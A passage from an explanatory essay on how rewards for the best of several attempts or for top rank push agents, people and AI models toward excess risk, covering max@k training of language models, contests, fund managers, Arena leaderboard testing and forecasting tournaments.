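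These declines differ from the long shot in the first example. A model can lose accuracy on easy problems while learning hard ones without taking more risks. Either way, someone who uses only one attempt gets a worse result.

### The cost of learning from rare successes

A large k makes rare events important, and rare events are hard to measure. Suppose one action succeeds 1% of the time and another 2%. Their chances of success differ by one percentage point on a single attempt, but over 100 attempts the first has a 63% chance of at least one success and the second has an 87% chance. A learner therefore has to estimate small probabilities much more precisely than it would for a single attempt.

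Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the cost for a learner that can sample any action in any situation. To come within ε of the best possible max@k, it needs on the order of

k · S · A · H³ / ε²

samples, where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an attempt. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors. This is k times the requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that no method can do better in general, and they give an algorithm that matches the bound when the rules of the task stay the same from step to step.

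They also show that independent attempts are not the best way to use a budget of k attempts. Suppose a safe action pays 0.5 with a 90% chance, a risky one pays 1 with a 25% chance, and the agent keeps the better result of two attempts. The best fixed plan is to try each action once, for an expected reward of 0.5875. The agent can raise this to 0.6075 by trying the safe action first, then the risky one if the safe one paid off, or the safe one again if it didn't. After a first success, the agent is sure of at least 0.5, so it loses nothing if the risky action fails.

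For some tasks with many attempts, adapting to the results so far improves the expected best reward by about 24%. To do this, the agent needs to know only its current situation, the best total from earlier attempts and its total so far in the current one.

Noise in the training updates is a separate problem. RSPO and Walder and Karkhanis's method never give a response a negative weight. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage because negative weights can make training unstable. Jiang and colleagues disagree. When they used Walder and Karkhanis's method to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model's answers quickly lost variety, and it scored lower than with GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@32. But Zhang and colleagues found that answers stayed more varied as k increased. Since the two methods use essentially the same weights for right-or-wrong answers, the difference probably comes from the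 training set-ups.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) clarify part of this dispute in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. They show that the positive weights give the correct update on average but leave avoidable noise in each step. Their remedy, MaxPO, calculates a response's advantage as the average best reward in groups of k responses that include it, minus the average best reward in groups of k that exclude it. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and k is 2. The correct response gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong response gets −1/3, so the advantages sum to zero. Under the older method, the correct response also gets 1, but the wrong ones get 0.

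In tests on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an indirect measure of gradient variance was 77.4% lower at the end of training with MaxPO than with Walder and Karkhanis's method. MaxPO also improved pass@256 by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts. All these language-model tests used mathematics problems with checkable answers, so they don't show how the method performs when the reward is unreliable.

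### When the appetite for variance is useful

Pass@k gives a model credit if any of its k attempts is right, but a user benefits only if there is a way to identify the right one. A proof checker or a thorough set of software tests can do this, and a failed attempt inside a sealed test environment wastes little more than computing time. Under those conditions, max@k measures what the principal wants, and a policy that often fails but sometimes does extremely well isn't taking excessive risk.

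Many products show the user only one answer. Barakat and colleagues add that attempts take time and money, that some problems have no reliable checker, and that a system often needs a good single answer to fall back on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability. It warns against switching between them to make a result look better. Taking the best of several attempts also inflates the score of a developer who submits many variants of a model to a leaderboard and publishes only the best.

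Even a small error rate in the checker can undo the benefit. Suppose a model is right on 1% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right, is 47%. If the user receives the first answer the checker accepts, she gets a right answer 16% of the time and a wrong one 82% of the time. More attempts raise the chance that she receives an answer, but about five in six accepted answers are still wrong.

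Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a pass@4 of 68% and a pass@16 of 99%. *MaP* (2025) found that raising k made scores on mathematics and coding follow training progress more closely, but had the opposite effect on multiple-choice tests. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a very large k also lets flawed reasoning reach the right answer by chance, and suggests keeping k between about 2 and 32.

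Failures can also do harm that the best attempt doesn't repair. Max@k counts only the best reward, so an attempt that deletes a customer's files is treated the same as one that does nothing, provided another attempt succeeds. In the example with five attempts, the long shot's expected best reward is 0.072 higher than the safe policy's, but on average four of its attempts fail. If each failure reduces the principal's payoff by more than 0.018, the safe policy is better.

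An objective that is wrong for the finished product may still be useful during training. The ARC-AGI-1 results show that rewarding the best of eight attempts can greatly improve the first attempt when ordinary training finds too few successes to learn from. In a mathematics experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model was as accurate on a single attempt as a model trained with k = 1 throughout, and it did better when given several attempts. Jiang and colleagues tried similar schedules that lowered β during training, but none gave better single-attempt accuracy than keeping β at 2.

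## Prizes for rank in contests and leaderboards

Entries in a contest compete with other people's entries, much as a model's attempts compete with each other when only the best one counts. A prize for first place gives every entrant a reward schedule whose shape depends on how their rivals score, even if the organiser doesn't think of it that way.

### How a prize for first place bends the reward

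Suppose ten equally good entrants all score about 70 and the highest score takes the whole prize, so each has a 10% chance of winning. One of them switches to a method that scores 75 with probability 0.3 and 50 otherwise. Her average score falls to 57.5, but her chance of winning rises to 30% because a 75 always wins. The risk is excessive for an organiser who wants good work from everyone.

If the organiser only punished whoever came last, the same switch would be foolish, because it would raise her chance of coming last from 10% to 70%.

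In these choices, the reward schedule is the chance of winning at each score. If each rival has a chance F(x) of scoring below x, and the rivals' scores are independent, an entrant who scores x beats all nine rivals with probability F(x)⁹. In the table, the rivals' scores are assumed to be spread evenly between 69 and 71.

| Score | Chance of coming first | Chance of avoiding last place |
|---|---|---|
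| 69 | 0% | 0% |
| 69.5 | 0.0004% | 92.5% |
| 70 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 70.5 | 7.5% | almost 100% |
| 71 | 100% | 100% |

The chance of coming first is convex in the score up to 71. Above that it is flat, because beating everyone by ten points earns no more than beating them by one. The chance of avoiding last place is concave and rises mostly at low scores.

The other entrants can copy the risky method. If all ten use it, each again wins a tenth of the time, but the average score falls from 70 to 57.5. No entrant gains by switching back alone, since a steady 70 would win only if all nine rivals scored 50, which happens 4% of the time.

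### When entrants can choose any spread

Entrants in that example could choose only one gamble. In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) let each entrant choose any distribution of nonnegative scores with a fixed mean μ. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no entrant can gain by being the only one to change.

In equilibrium the expected prize rises in a straight line with the score, up to the highest score anyone attempts. If some range of scores earned more than its share, entrants would move probability there until the advantage disappeared. So the rivals' gambling straightens the curve that led them to gamble, and by then everyone's results are spread out. With n entrants and prizes from v₁ for the lowest rank to vₙ for the highest, the top score is

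μ · n · (vₙ − v₁) / Σ(vᵢ − v₁).

If the winner took everything, ten entrants who can each average 70 would spread their scores from 0 to 700, and half of all scores would be below 1.4. If everyone except the last received the same prize, the entrants would still average 70, but their scores would range from 0 to about 78, and half would be above 77.6. A convex list of prizes produces positive skewness, with many poor scores and a few very good ones, and a concave list produces the reverse. Real contests seldom allow scores ten times the average, but the direction of the skew doesn't depend on such extremes.

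Only the amount by which each prize exceeds the lowest one affects how much risk entrants take. If the prizes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, moving 0.75 from the winner to the person in last place makes them more equal, but Fang and colleagues show that entrants then take more risk because they lose less by coming last. Punishing only the worst entrant usually reduces risk because it makes coming last worse. Extending the punishment to more of the low ranks increases risk again, since someone heading for one of those ranks has less to lose.

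Fang and colleagues tested these predictions on 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student placed 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50. A budget limited the average score to 9. The computer then drew a score from each student's distribution and ranked the group. Students played 20 rounds, and the researchers paid them for one drawn at random. The table covers the groups of four.

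| Prizes, lowest rank to highest | Predicted standard deviation | Chosen standard deviation | Predicted skewness | Chosen skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |

The order is as predicted, although the differences between the second and third rows and between the last two rows could be due to chance. Only the winner-take-all prize produced positive skewness. Risk aversion may partly explain why the prizes in the second row did not. Each of those prizes is three times the one below it, so they would look evenly spaced to a student who valued money by its logarithm, and the theory would then predict a skewness of zero. Risk aversion can't explain the shortfall in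 the first row, because with only two different prizes even a cautious student should maximise her chance of winning.

More competition for one large prize also increased risk. In groups of two with prizes of 10 and 370, students chose a standard deviation of 6.2 and a skewness of −0.16. Adding two more entrants and two more prizes of 10 raised these to 9.2 and 0.40. Merging three of the two-person groups into a group of six with three winners should also have increased the standard deviation, but it had no clear effect.

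### Deciding when to stop a private gamble

Entrants rarely pick a distribution from a menu. A fund manager, for example, watches her portfolio rise and fall and decides when to move it into cash. Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, model this as a stopping problem. Each player starts with x₀ and holds a gamble whose value at time t is

Xₜ = x₀ + μt + σBₜ,

where μ is now the drift, or average change per unit of time, σ is the size of the random movements and B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a coin-flip walk. Players see only their own value. Each can stop at any time and must stop on reaching zero, and whoever stops at the highest value wins the only prize.

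If the drift is negative, play loses money on average, and a player paid in proportion to her final value would stop at once. In the contest, everyone stopping at once can't be an equilibrium. Suppose two players start with 100, σ is 1, the drift is −0.01, and the rival stops immediately. A player who continues until she has either 101 or nothing reaches 101 about 98% of the time. She gives up a certain tie for a 98% chance of winning and a 2% chance of losing everything.

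Players must therefore mix their stopping points so that the rival can't exploit them. In equilibrium, a player who continues for another instant must neither raise nor lower her chance of winning, u(x), on average. This gives the equation

μu′(x) + ½σ²u″(x) = 0.

For two players, solving it gives the chance that a player stops at or below x:

F(x) = ½ · (exp(−2μx/σ²) − 1) / (exp(−2μx₀/σ²) − 1),

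up to the point where F reaches 1. With no drift and a start of 100, every final value from 0 to 200 is equally likely. A player can achieve this by drawing a random number between 0 and 100 and stopping once she has gained or lost that much.

Seel and Strack's main result is that players lose the most when the gamble is only slightly unfavourable. The average loss equals the loss per unit of time multiplied by the average playing time.

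| Drift | Average time before stopping | Average final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,333 | 100 |
| −0.001 | 2,766 | 97.2 |
| −0.01 | 858 | 91.4 |
| −0.1 | 15 | 98.5 |

At a drift of −0.001, the players gamble for a long time but lose little per unit of time. At −0.01, they play for about a third as long but lose ten times as much per unit of time, so the total loss triples. At −0.1, they stop almost immediately. A firm that pays its managers by rank could therefore lose more when its investments are slightly bad than when they are terrible.

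The players need to be able to react as the gamble unfolds. Seel and Strack point out that if each had to fix a stopping date in advance, both would stop at once under a negative drift. Watching the gamble lets a player aim for a likely small gain while accepting a rare large loss.

A player who starts behind takes more risk. If one player starts with 50 and the other with 100, the player with 50 first gambles until she has either 100 or nothing. With no drift, these two outcomes are equally likely. If she reaches 100, she then plays as her opponent does.

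### Spreading the reward over more ranks

Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, keep this model but let the principal divide a fixed reward among the ranks. They prove that a more equal division makes players stop sooner on average, whatever the drift. Their formulas give the following results for three players who start at 100, with a drift of −0.01 and σ = 1.

| Shares for first, second and third | Average final value | Average value of the best player |
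|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 81 | 120 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 91 | 116 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 94 | 113 |

Paying the top two equally reduces the average loss from 19 to 6, but it also lowers the best player's average result. Nutz and Zhang prove that winner-take-all always gives the highest expected value for the best player, even when the gamble loses money on average. A firm that will build only the winning design may therefore want a single prize, while an investor whose money is spread across all the managers would want the reverse if the gamble loses money on average. If it makes money on average, more gambling also raises the average result across players, so winner-take-all is best for both the firm and the investor.

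A principal who cares about a middle rank may do best by also rewarding players below it. With ten players and no drift, for example, the result in fifth place is highest when the top seven receive equal rewards.

These models leave out effort, which is often the reason for holding a contest. Seel and Strack cite Hvide (2002), who found that players who can raise their variance for free choose the maximum and make little effort, since the result then depends on luck. But Ryvkin et al. (2022), in *Gambling in Contests*, found that letting equally able players gamble in a winner-take-all contest can raise both their effort and their earnings. Without gambling, these players have to vary their effort unpredictably, which is wasteful if each extra hour of work is harder than the last. Limiting how much they gamble can raise effort further, so whether gambling hurts the organiser depends partly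 on how much of it the rules allow.

### Do people gamble because of the prize?

In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) tested the stopping model on 240 students at Maastricht University. A number on each student's screen started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 every quarter of a second for up to 90 seconds. In the contest, the student in each pair who stopped at the higher number won the prize. A comparison task had no opponent, and the chance of winning was the final number divided by 30, so the best strategy was to stop immediately.

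| Chance of an upward step | Average in contest | Predicted | Average without opponent | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 14.7 | 14.5 | 14.2 | 15 |
| 47% | 12.9 | 13.7 | 12.7 | 15 |
| 33.8% | 14.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 15 |

The contest results fit the theory well, and students lost most under the middle drift. But they lost about as much without competitors, so most of them seem to have gambled because they liked gambling or misjudged it. Under the worst drift, students finished slightly higher in the contest than alone, so competition may have displaced some of their taste for risk.

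This makes the contest a weaker explanation for the losses in that experiment. Fang and colleagues provide better evidence that prizes matter, because they changed the prizes and kept the task the same. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) also varied the competition, in a tournament where the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when there were fewer contestants. They also took less risk when they no longer saw what the previous winner had done, so some of the excess risk-taking probably came from copying lucky winners.

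Rank can affect risk-taking even when no money depends on it. Embrey and colleagues cite Kirchler and colleagues (2018), who found that financial professionals took more risk when they were told their rank, whereas students did so only when their pay depended on rank. They also cite Dijk and colleagues (2014), whose student investors chose positively skewed assets when they were behind and negatively skewed ones when they were ahead. A trailing investor wants a small chance of a large gain, while a leader can accept a small chance of a large loss in exchange for a likely small gain.

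### Fund managers who fall behind

Mutual fund managers compete in something like an annual tournament. Investors put much more new money into top-ranked funds than they withdraw from low-ranked ones, and funds earn fees on the money they manage, so a fund's income is convex in its rank. A manager who is behind at mid-year therefore has a reason to take more risk in the second half.

Using monthly returns, Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks found in 1996 that managers who were behind at mid-year increased their funds' volatility more than those who were ahead. Jeffrey Busse found no such difference in 2001 when he used daily returns, which measure volatility over half a year much more precisely. He attributed the earlier finding to bias in the monthly estimates.

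The incentive to take risk also varies between managers and over time. Fang and colleagues cite Kempf and colleagues (2009), who found that the risk of losing their jobs restrains managers, and Chevalier and Ellison (1999), who found that young managers' risk of dismissal rises steeply at the bottom of the ranking. The effective prize schedule may therefore be concave for young managers. They also cite Kim (2019), who found that between 2000 and 2008 investors' response to rankings became less convex and funds took less risk. That fits the theory, but many other things changed in those years. The fund evidence supports an influence of rank on risk in some conditions, but not a general rule that managers gamble whenever they trail at mid-year.

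### Learning agents selected by rank

Some training methods copy only the policies that rank highest, so being copied is a prize for rank, and a policy that just misses the cut is not copied. Evolutionary methods test a population of policies, discard the low scorers and make altered copies of the high scorers. In population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, many networks train side by side, and those near the bottom of the ranking periodically copy the weights and settings of those near the top.

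A simple calculation suggests how this could favour variable policies. Suppose half the policies score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 1 per test, and the other half score 69 with a standard deviation of 5. The scores are normally distributed, and the training program keeps the top tenth of all the policies by average score.

| Tests per policy | Share of survivors from the steadier, better half |
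|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1% |
| 25 | 48% |
| 100 | 93% |

When each policy is tested only once, almost all the survivors come from the worse half. Averaging over more tests removes that half's advantage because a lucky result then counts for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the steadier policy, though noise might slow the learning.

This is an inference from the arithmetic of selection, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real training runs. The effect also requires that policies differ in how variable their results are and that copies inherit the difference. If all policies are equally noisy, selection by rank favors lucky ones but doesn't push the population toward higher variance. Developers can also rank policies by a long-run average, and some evolutionary methods give a policy credit for every step up the ranking instead of using a single cut-off.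 Prizes are then linear in rank, so one extraordinary score counts for little more than a good one.

In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against copies of itself, often with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the margin of victory has no effect. Variance then helps a player who is behind and hurts one who is ahead, as when an ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minutes replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, maximised its chance of winning, and commentators noticed that it often gave up points to make a lead safer. This evidence comes from watching its games, not from a controlled measurement of its attitude to risk.

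In Go, the principal only wants to win, so none of this is excessive. The problem would arise if developers used the same reward for a task where the size of the result matters. Suppose they trained a trading agent by rewarding it only for finishing with more money than a copy of itself. If self-play found the equilibrium of the stopping game with a drift of −0.01, both agents would lose about 9% of their money on average, but each would still win half the time, so the loss would not show in their win rates. This prediction comes from Seel and Strack's theory, and a learning algorithm might settle on different behaviour.

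### The best of 27 private variants

Public leaderboards rank AI models by score, and first place brings a developer customers and attention. On the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (now Arena), users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each AI model that accounts for the strength of its opponents.

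Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were testing many unreleased model variants on Arena under anonymous labels, with no obligation to publish the scores. For January to March 2025, they counted 10 variants from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

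A developer who tests several variants in private and publishes only the best score is rewarded much like a model trained on max@k. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score will then be, on average, about two standard deviations above their true quality. This gain comes from discarding the other 26 scores and requires neither a better variant nor a riskier design.

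To show that a developer can benefit from publishing only its best score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Chance could easily produce this 17-point gap, since each score had a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. That margin implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce.

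Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but report its size inconsistently. They give an increase of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

### Luck and real differences between variants

Arena disputed these findings in a published reply. It said that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It calculated that the best of 50 variants gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as users cast new votes.

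Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation combined two different things. Variants can differ in true quality, and they can be lucky. Arena argues that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and that only luck distorts the result. For M identical variants with n votes each, the note gives the size of that distortion as proportional to

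√(log M / n).

The distortion therefore grows slowly with the number of variants and halves when each variant gets four times as many votes. This probably explains much of the gap between Arena's 11 points and the 22 points implied by Singh and colleagues' wide margins of error.

The distinction is sound. For example, suppose the true quality of 27 variants has a standard deviation of 15 points and measurement error has a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will be about 36 points above the average variant. Around 25 of those points are real, and the other 11 are luck that fresh votes on the winner would remove.

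Arena rankings can still mislead. Developers who may test only one variant have less chance to find their best, so in Singh and colleagues' simulation a weaker family of models with private testing overtook a stronger one without it. A variant can also please Arena's voters more without being better at other work. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the public release.

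Private testing also lets developers collect users' questions, an advantage that doesn't depend on luck. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with more data from Arena, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show an equal gain on the live leaderboard.

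### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit, such as three, on how many variants a developer can test at once. In its reply, Arena instead promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, labels a model "preliminary" if its developer tested it anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants, but requires only "enough" fresh votes. A developer that wants a score at launch must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Developers can still test several variants privately, with no fixed limit, and Arena shares those scores only with the developer. Once Arena begins testing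 a public model, however, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the result.

A label with fresh votes corrects for luck if readers pay attention to the label or if Arena counts only the new votes. If Arena adds the new votes to the old ones, the lucky votes stay in the average and the error shrinks gradually. About half the error remains when there are as many new votes as old ones.

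The same error can arise without any private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that when a leaderboard ranks noisy scores, the top model has probably had some good luck, which inflates its score. Economists call this the winner's curse. The paper proposes a correction for each rank, though this can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as small as the noise. The paper also advises developers to claim first place only if their lead exceeds the expected inflation. Halving that inflation takes about four times as many test tasks.

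### Do developers choose variance on purpose?

A developer that publishes only its best score would gain from making its private variants more different, even if that lowered their average score. With 27 variants, raising the standard deviation of the scores from 10 to 15 adds about 10 points to the expected maximum, so the expected maximum would still rise if the average fell by 5. Singh and colleagues expect developers to consider this when choosing their variants, and they did so themselves in their second test.

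Their data don't show that other developers deliberately take risks. A company that tests 27 variants may be trying to find the best one, and it would do the same if scores had no noise. Tuning a model for Arena's voters isn't deliberate risk-taking either, because it raises the average score and needs no extra variance. To show that a developer sought risk, researchers would need to know what the unpublished variants were and whether the developer had preferred erratic ones to steadier ones that it expected to do better.

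Even then, the harm would differ from that in the trading example because the rejected variants never reach customers, so their failures waste little more than the voters' time and the developer's computing. Customers are harmed if the published variant is worse than they would expect from its score, and competitors are harmed if they could test only one variant.

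## Exaggerated forecasts in prediction tournaments

Forecasting tournaments rank people, and increasingly AI systems, by their total scores on a set of questions. The scores usually come from a proper scoring rule, which favours honest reports. But when only the highest total earns a prize, honest reports may not give a forecaster the best chance of winning it.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one event and two forecasters. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. Under the quadratic score, reporting 95% lowers her expected score only from 0.84 to 0.8175 but quadruples her chance of winning. The second forecaster has the same reason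 to report a higher probability than she does. If they split ties evenly, neither gains by reporting a lower probability once both report 100%.

### Caring about the score and the rival

Many forecasters care about both their accuracy and their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who each receive a proper score plus a bonus for doing better than the other. In this model, a forecaster who wants to beat an honest rival should typically push their forecast toward 0 or 1.

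A simplified version shows how the bonus does this. Suppose a forecaster with belief p puts weight w on winning and 1 − w on her quadratic score, and thinks her rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever happens. If she reports r, her chance of winning is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

This is also her expected score under the improper rule that gives her the probability she assigned to the actual outcome. Her best report is

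p + w(2p − 1) / (2(1 − w)),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. A belief of 70% becomes a report of 80% when w is one third, 90% when w is one half, and 100% when w is 0.6 or more. A belief of 50% stays at 50%, because exaggerating in either direction is as likely to lose as to win.

Lichtendahl and Winkler also studied the equilibrium in which both forecasters care about winning and each allows for the other's exaggeration. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) solve an extreme case in which only winning counts. One forecaster knows that an event has, say, a 70% chance of going a particular way, and the other knows nothing. In equilibrium the informed forecaster reports that outcome as certain, and the uninformed one picks 0% or 100% at random. This random bluffing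 raises the uninformed forecaster's chance of winning to 40%, compared with 30% if both were honest.

A reader of those reports would see two people who claim to be certain, one of whom has no information. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that, in less extreme cases, exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and that a decision maker who understands the forecasters' incentives can correct for it. In the simplified version with w at one third, she can read a report of 80% as a belief of 70%. But forecasters report 100% for every belief above about 83%, so she can't tell those beliefs apart.

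### Optimising for the top five

Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the US college basketball tournament. Entrants submit a probability for every possible pairing of teams, and in 2017 each could enter two sets of forecasts. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* reports that Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the company, won that year against more than 440 competitors.

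Landgraf described his method in an interview reprinted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017). He built one model of the games and another, fitted to entries from 2015, of what his competitors would submit. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times. A general-purpose optimiser was slow and gave poor results, so he drew many pairs of forecasts from his model of the games and kept the pair that finished in the top five most often. He estimated that this pair had a 25% chance of a top-five finish, compared with 15% for submitting his average forecast.

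Some of that gain came from having a second entry, so the ten points overstate the benefit of strategic forecasting. Landgraf's victory also doesn't show that the method caused his success, since he estimated that it would miss the top five three times out of four. Still, a skilled entrant put work into something other than accuracy. Witkowski and colleagues count this as a separate harm to the organiser, because predicting the other entrants takes time away from predicting the games.

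Another entrant thought the same way. Arfa (2015), whose team finished 79th of 341 in that year's contest, advised others to gamble more by adjusting their predictions for a few games by hand, and said that most of the top and bottom teams had done so. The contest's logarithmic scoring makes that claim plausible. Giving a team 99% instead of 50% in one evenly matched game lowers an entrant's average loss over 63 games by about 0.011 if the team wins, and raises it by 0.062 if the team loses. Arfa's team was 0.041 behind the winner. Four successful gambles of this kind would have closed that gap, and the chance of all four succeeding is one in sixteen.

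### Why the most accurate forecaster may not win

Even if everyone reports honestly, ranking forecasters can reward variance. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulates contestants who each answer 100 questions with random errors, whose typical size differs between contestants. In a contest between two people, one with a typical error of 10 percentage points beats one with a typical error of 15 about three quarters of the time. But in a simulated tournament of 300 contestants, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

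The best forecasters give almost the same probabilities, so they get almost the same score. Weaker forecasters vary more, and a few happen to err toward what actually occurs. Suppose the questions are 100 fair coin flips, and each forecast is penalized by its squared error. Someone who always forecasts 50% gets a total penalty of exactly 25, while someone who picks 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) puts the weaker forecaster's chance of beating the perfect one at 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400. Against ten such rivals making independent errors, the perfect forecaster loses to at least one more than 80% of the time over 100 questions and about a fifth of the time over 400.

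None of these contestants is exploiting the rules. But a very accurate forecaster who cared only about winning would improve her chances by deliberately adding some errors to her forecasts.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that some forecasters are near-perfect. When Aldous gave even the best contestants errors of 15 points, better forecasters did win more often, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, but acknowledges that people who rely on the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. The Good Judgment Project, a US government-funded tournament, found evidence of lasting skill. It moved its top performers into elite teams, and they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions in the following years. A long record is therefore much better evidence of skill than a single win.

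### When the best forecaster should hedge

Monroe and colleagues show that a forecaster who is far ahead of the others can gain by understating her beliefs. This is an exception to what they call folklore, the expectation that the incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of questions grows because luck averages out.

Suppose a tournament covers 100 independent events, each with one outcome that has a 70% chance. One forecaster knows these probabilities, and everyone else reports 50% on every event. If she reports 70% for the likelier outcomes, she wins outright as long as fewer than 40 events go against her, which happens 97.9% of the time. If she reports 60%, she wins as long as fewer than 45 do, which happens 99.9% of the time. Reporting 60% lowers her expected quadratic score per event from 0.79 to 0.78, but it also makes her score vary less, which helps her win because she already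 has a large advantage. This is excessive caution rather than excessive risk, and the organiser gets less accurate forecasts.

Monroe and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their setup, there are at least 32 events, and the informed forecaster is 90% confident in one outcome of each. If everyone else is roughly honest, she does better by reporting 70% on every event than with any set of reports close to her true beliefs. So there is no equilibrium in which everyone reports almost honestly, however many events are added. They don't find the equilibrium for large tournaments.

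They do solve a case with two events and two forecasters. If the informed forecaster knows that each event has a 60% chance of going a certain way, she never reports 60%. She reports 50% on both events 37.5% of the time, and otherwise reports certainty on one and 50% on the other. She therefore both hedges and exaggerates, and her choice between these two sets of reports must be unpredictable.

*Who has the best probabilities?* describes how its author, when leading a tournament with only a few games left, once submitted much more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones. It suggests requiring everyone to submit all their forecasts in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to the standings.

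Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will report almost honestly if each is quite uncertain how the scores will turn out and believes her chance of winning stays roughly between 20% and 80%. Her chance of winning then rises almost in a straight line with her score over the range that one question can affect, so she does best to maximise her expected score on that question. The departure from honesty that the result allows shrinks slowly as events are added, roughly as one over the fourth root of their number.

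But more events also make a fixed difference in skill more decisive, until the weaker forecaster has no realistic chance of winning. So there have to be enough events that each one matters little, but not so many that the better forecaster is sure to win. A third strong competitor causes another problem, because each forecaster then has to beat the better of two rivals. Monroe and colleagues expect this to bring exaggeration back among the leaders of real contests. They still conjecture that with enough events the best forecaster will usually win, even if the reports are dishonest.

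### Reputation and the rules of forecasting platforms

Prizes for rank can be non-monetary. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the top 2% can become "superforecasters", a title that brings professional recognition. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, note that this gives forecasters another reason to care about rank. They also argue that Metaculus tournaments at the time encouraged people to distort their probabilities for a chance at one of the few paid places.

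Other platform rules distort behaviour even without a winner's prize. Sempere and Lawsen prove that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule wasn't proper, so a forecaster could sometimes improve her expected score by reporting a much higher probability than she believed. They also show that ranking people by their average quadratic penalty discourages them from answering hard questions. Someone with an average penalty of 0.16 should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, because even if she knows that probability exactly, her expected penalty on the question is above 0.16.

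Adding up scores relative to other forecasters removes that problem but rewards copying. If half the crowd says 20% and the other half says 80%, a newcomer who knows nothing about the question can copy the 50% average and get a penalty of 0.25, which is 0.09 better than the others' average of 0.34. Sempere and Lawsen add that copied forecasts make the crowd's average slower to respond to news, and that any comparison with rivals discourages people from sharing what they know.

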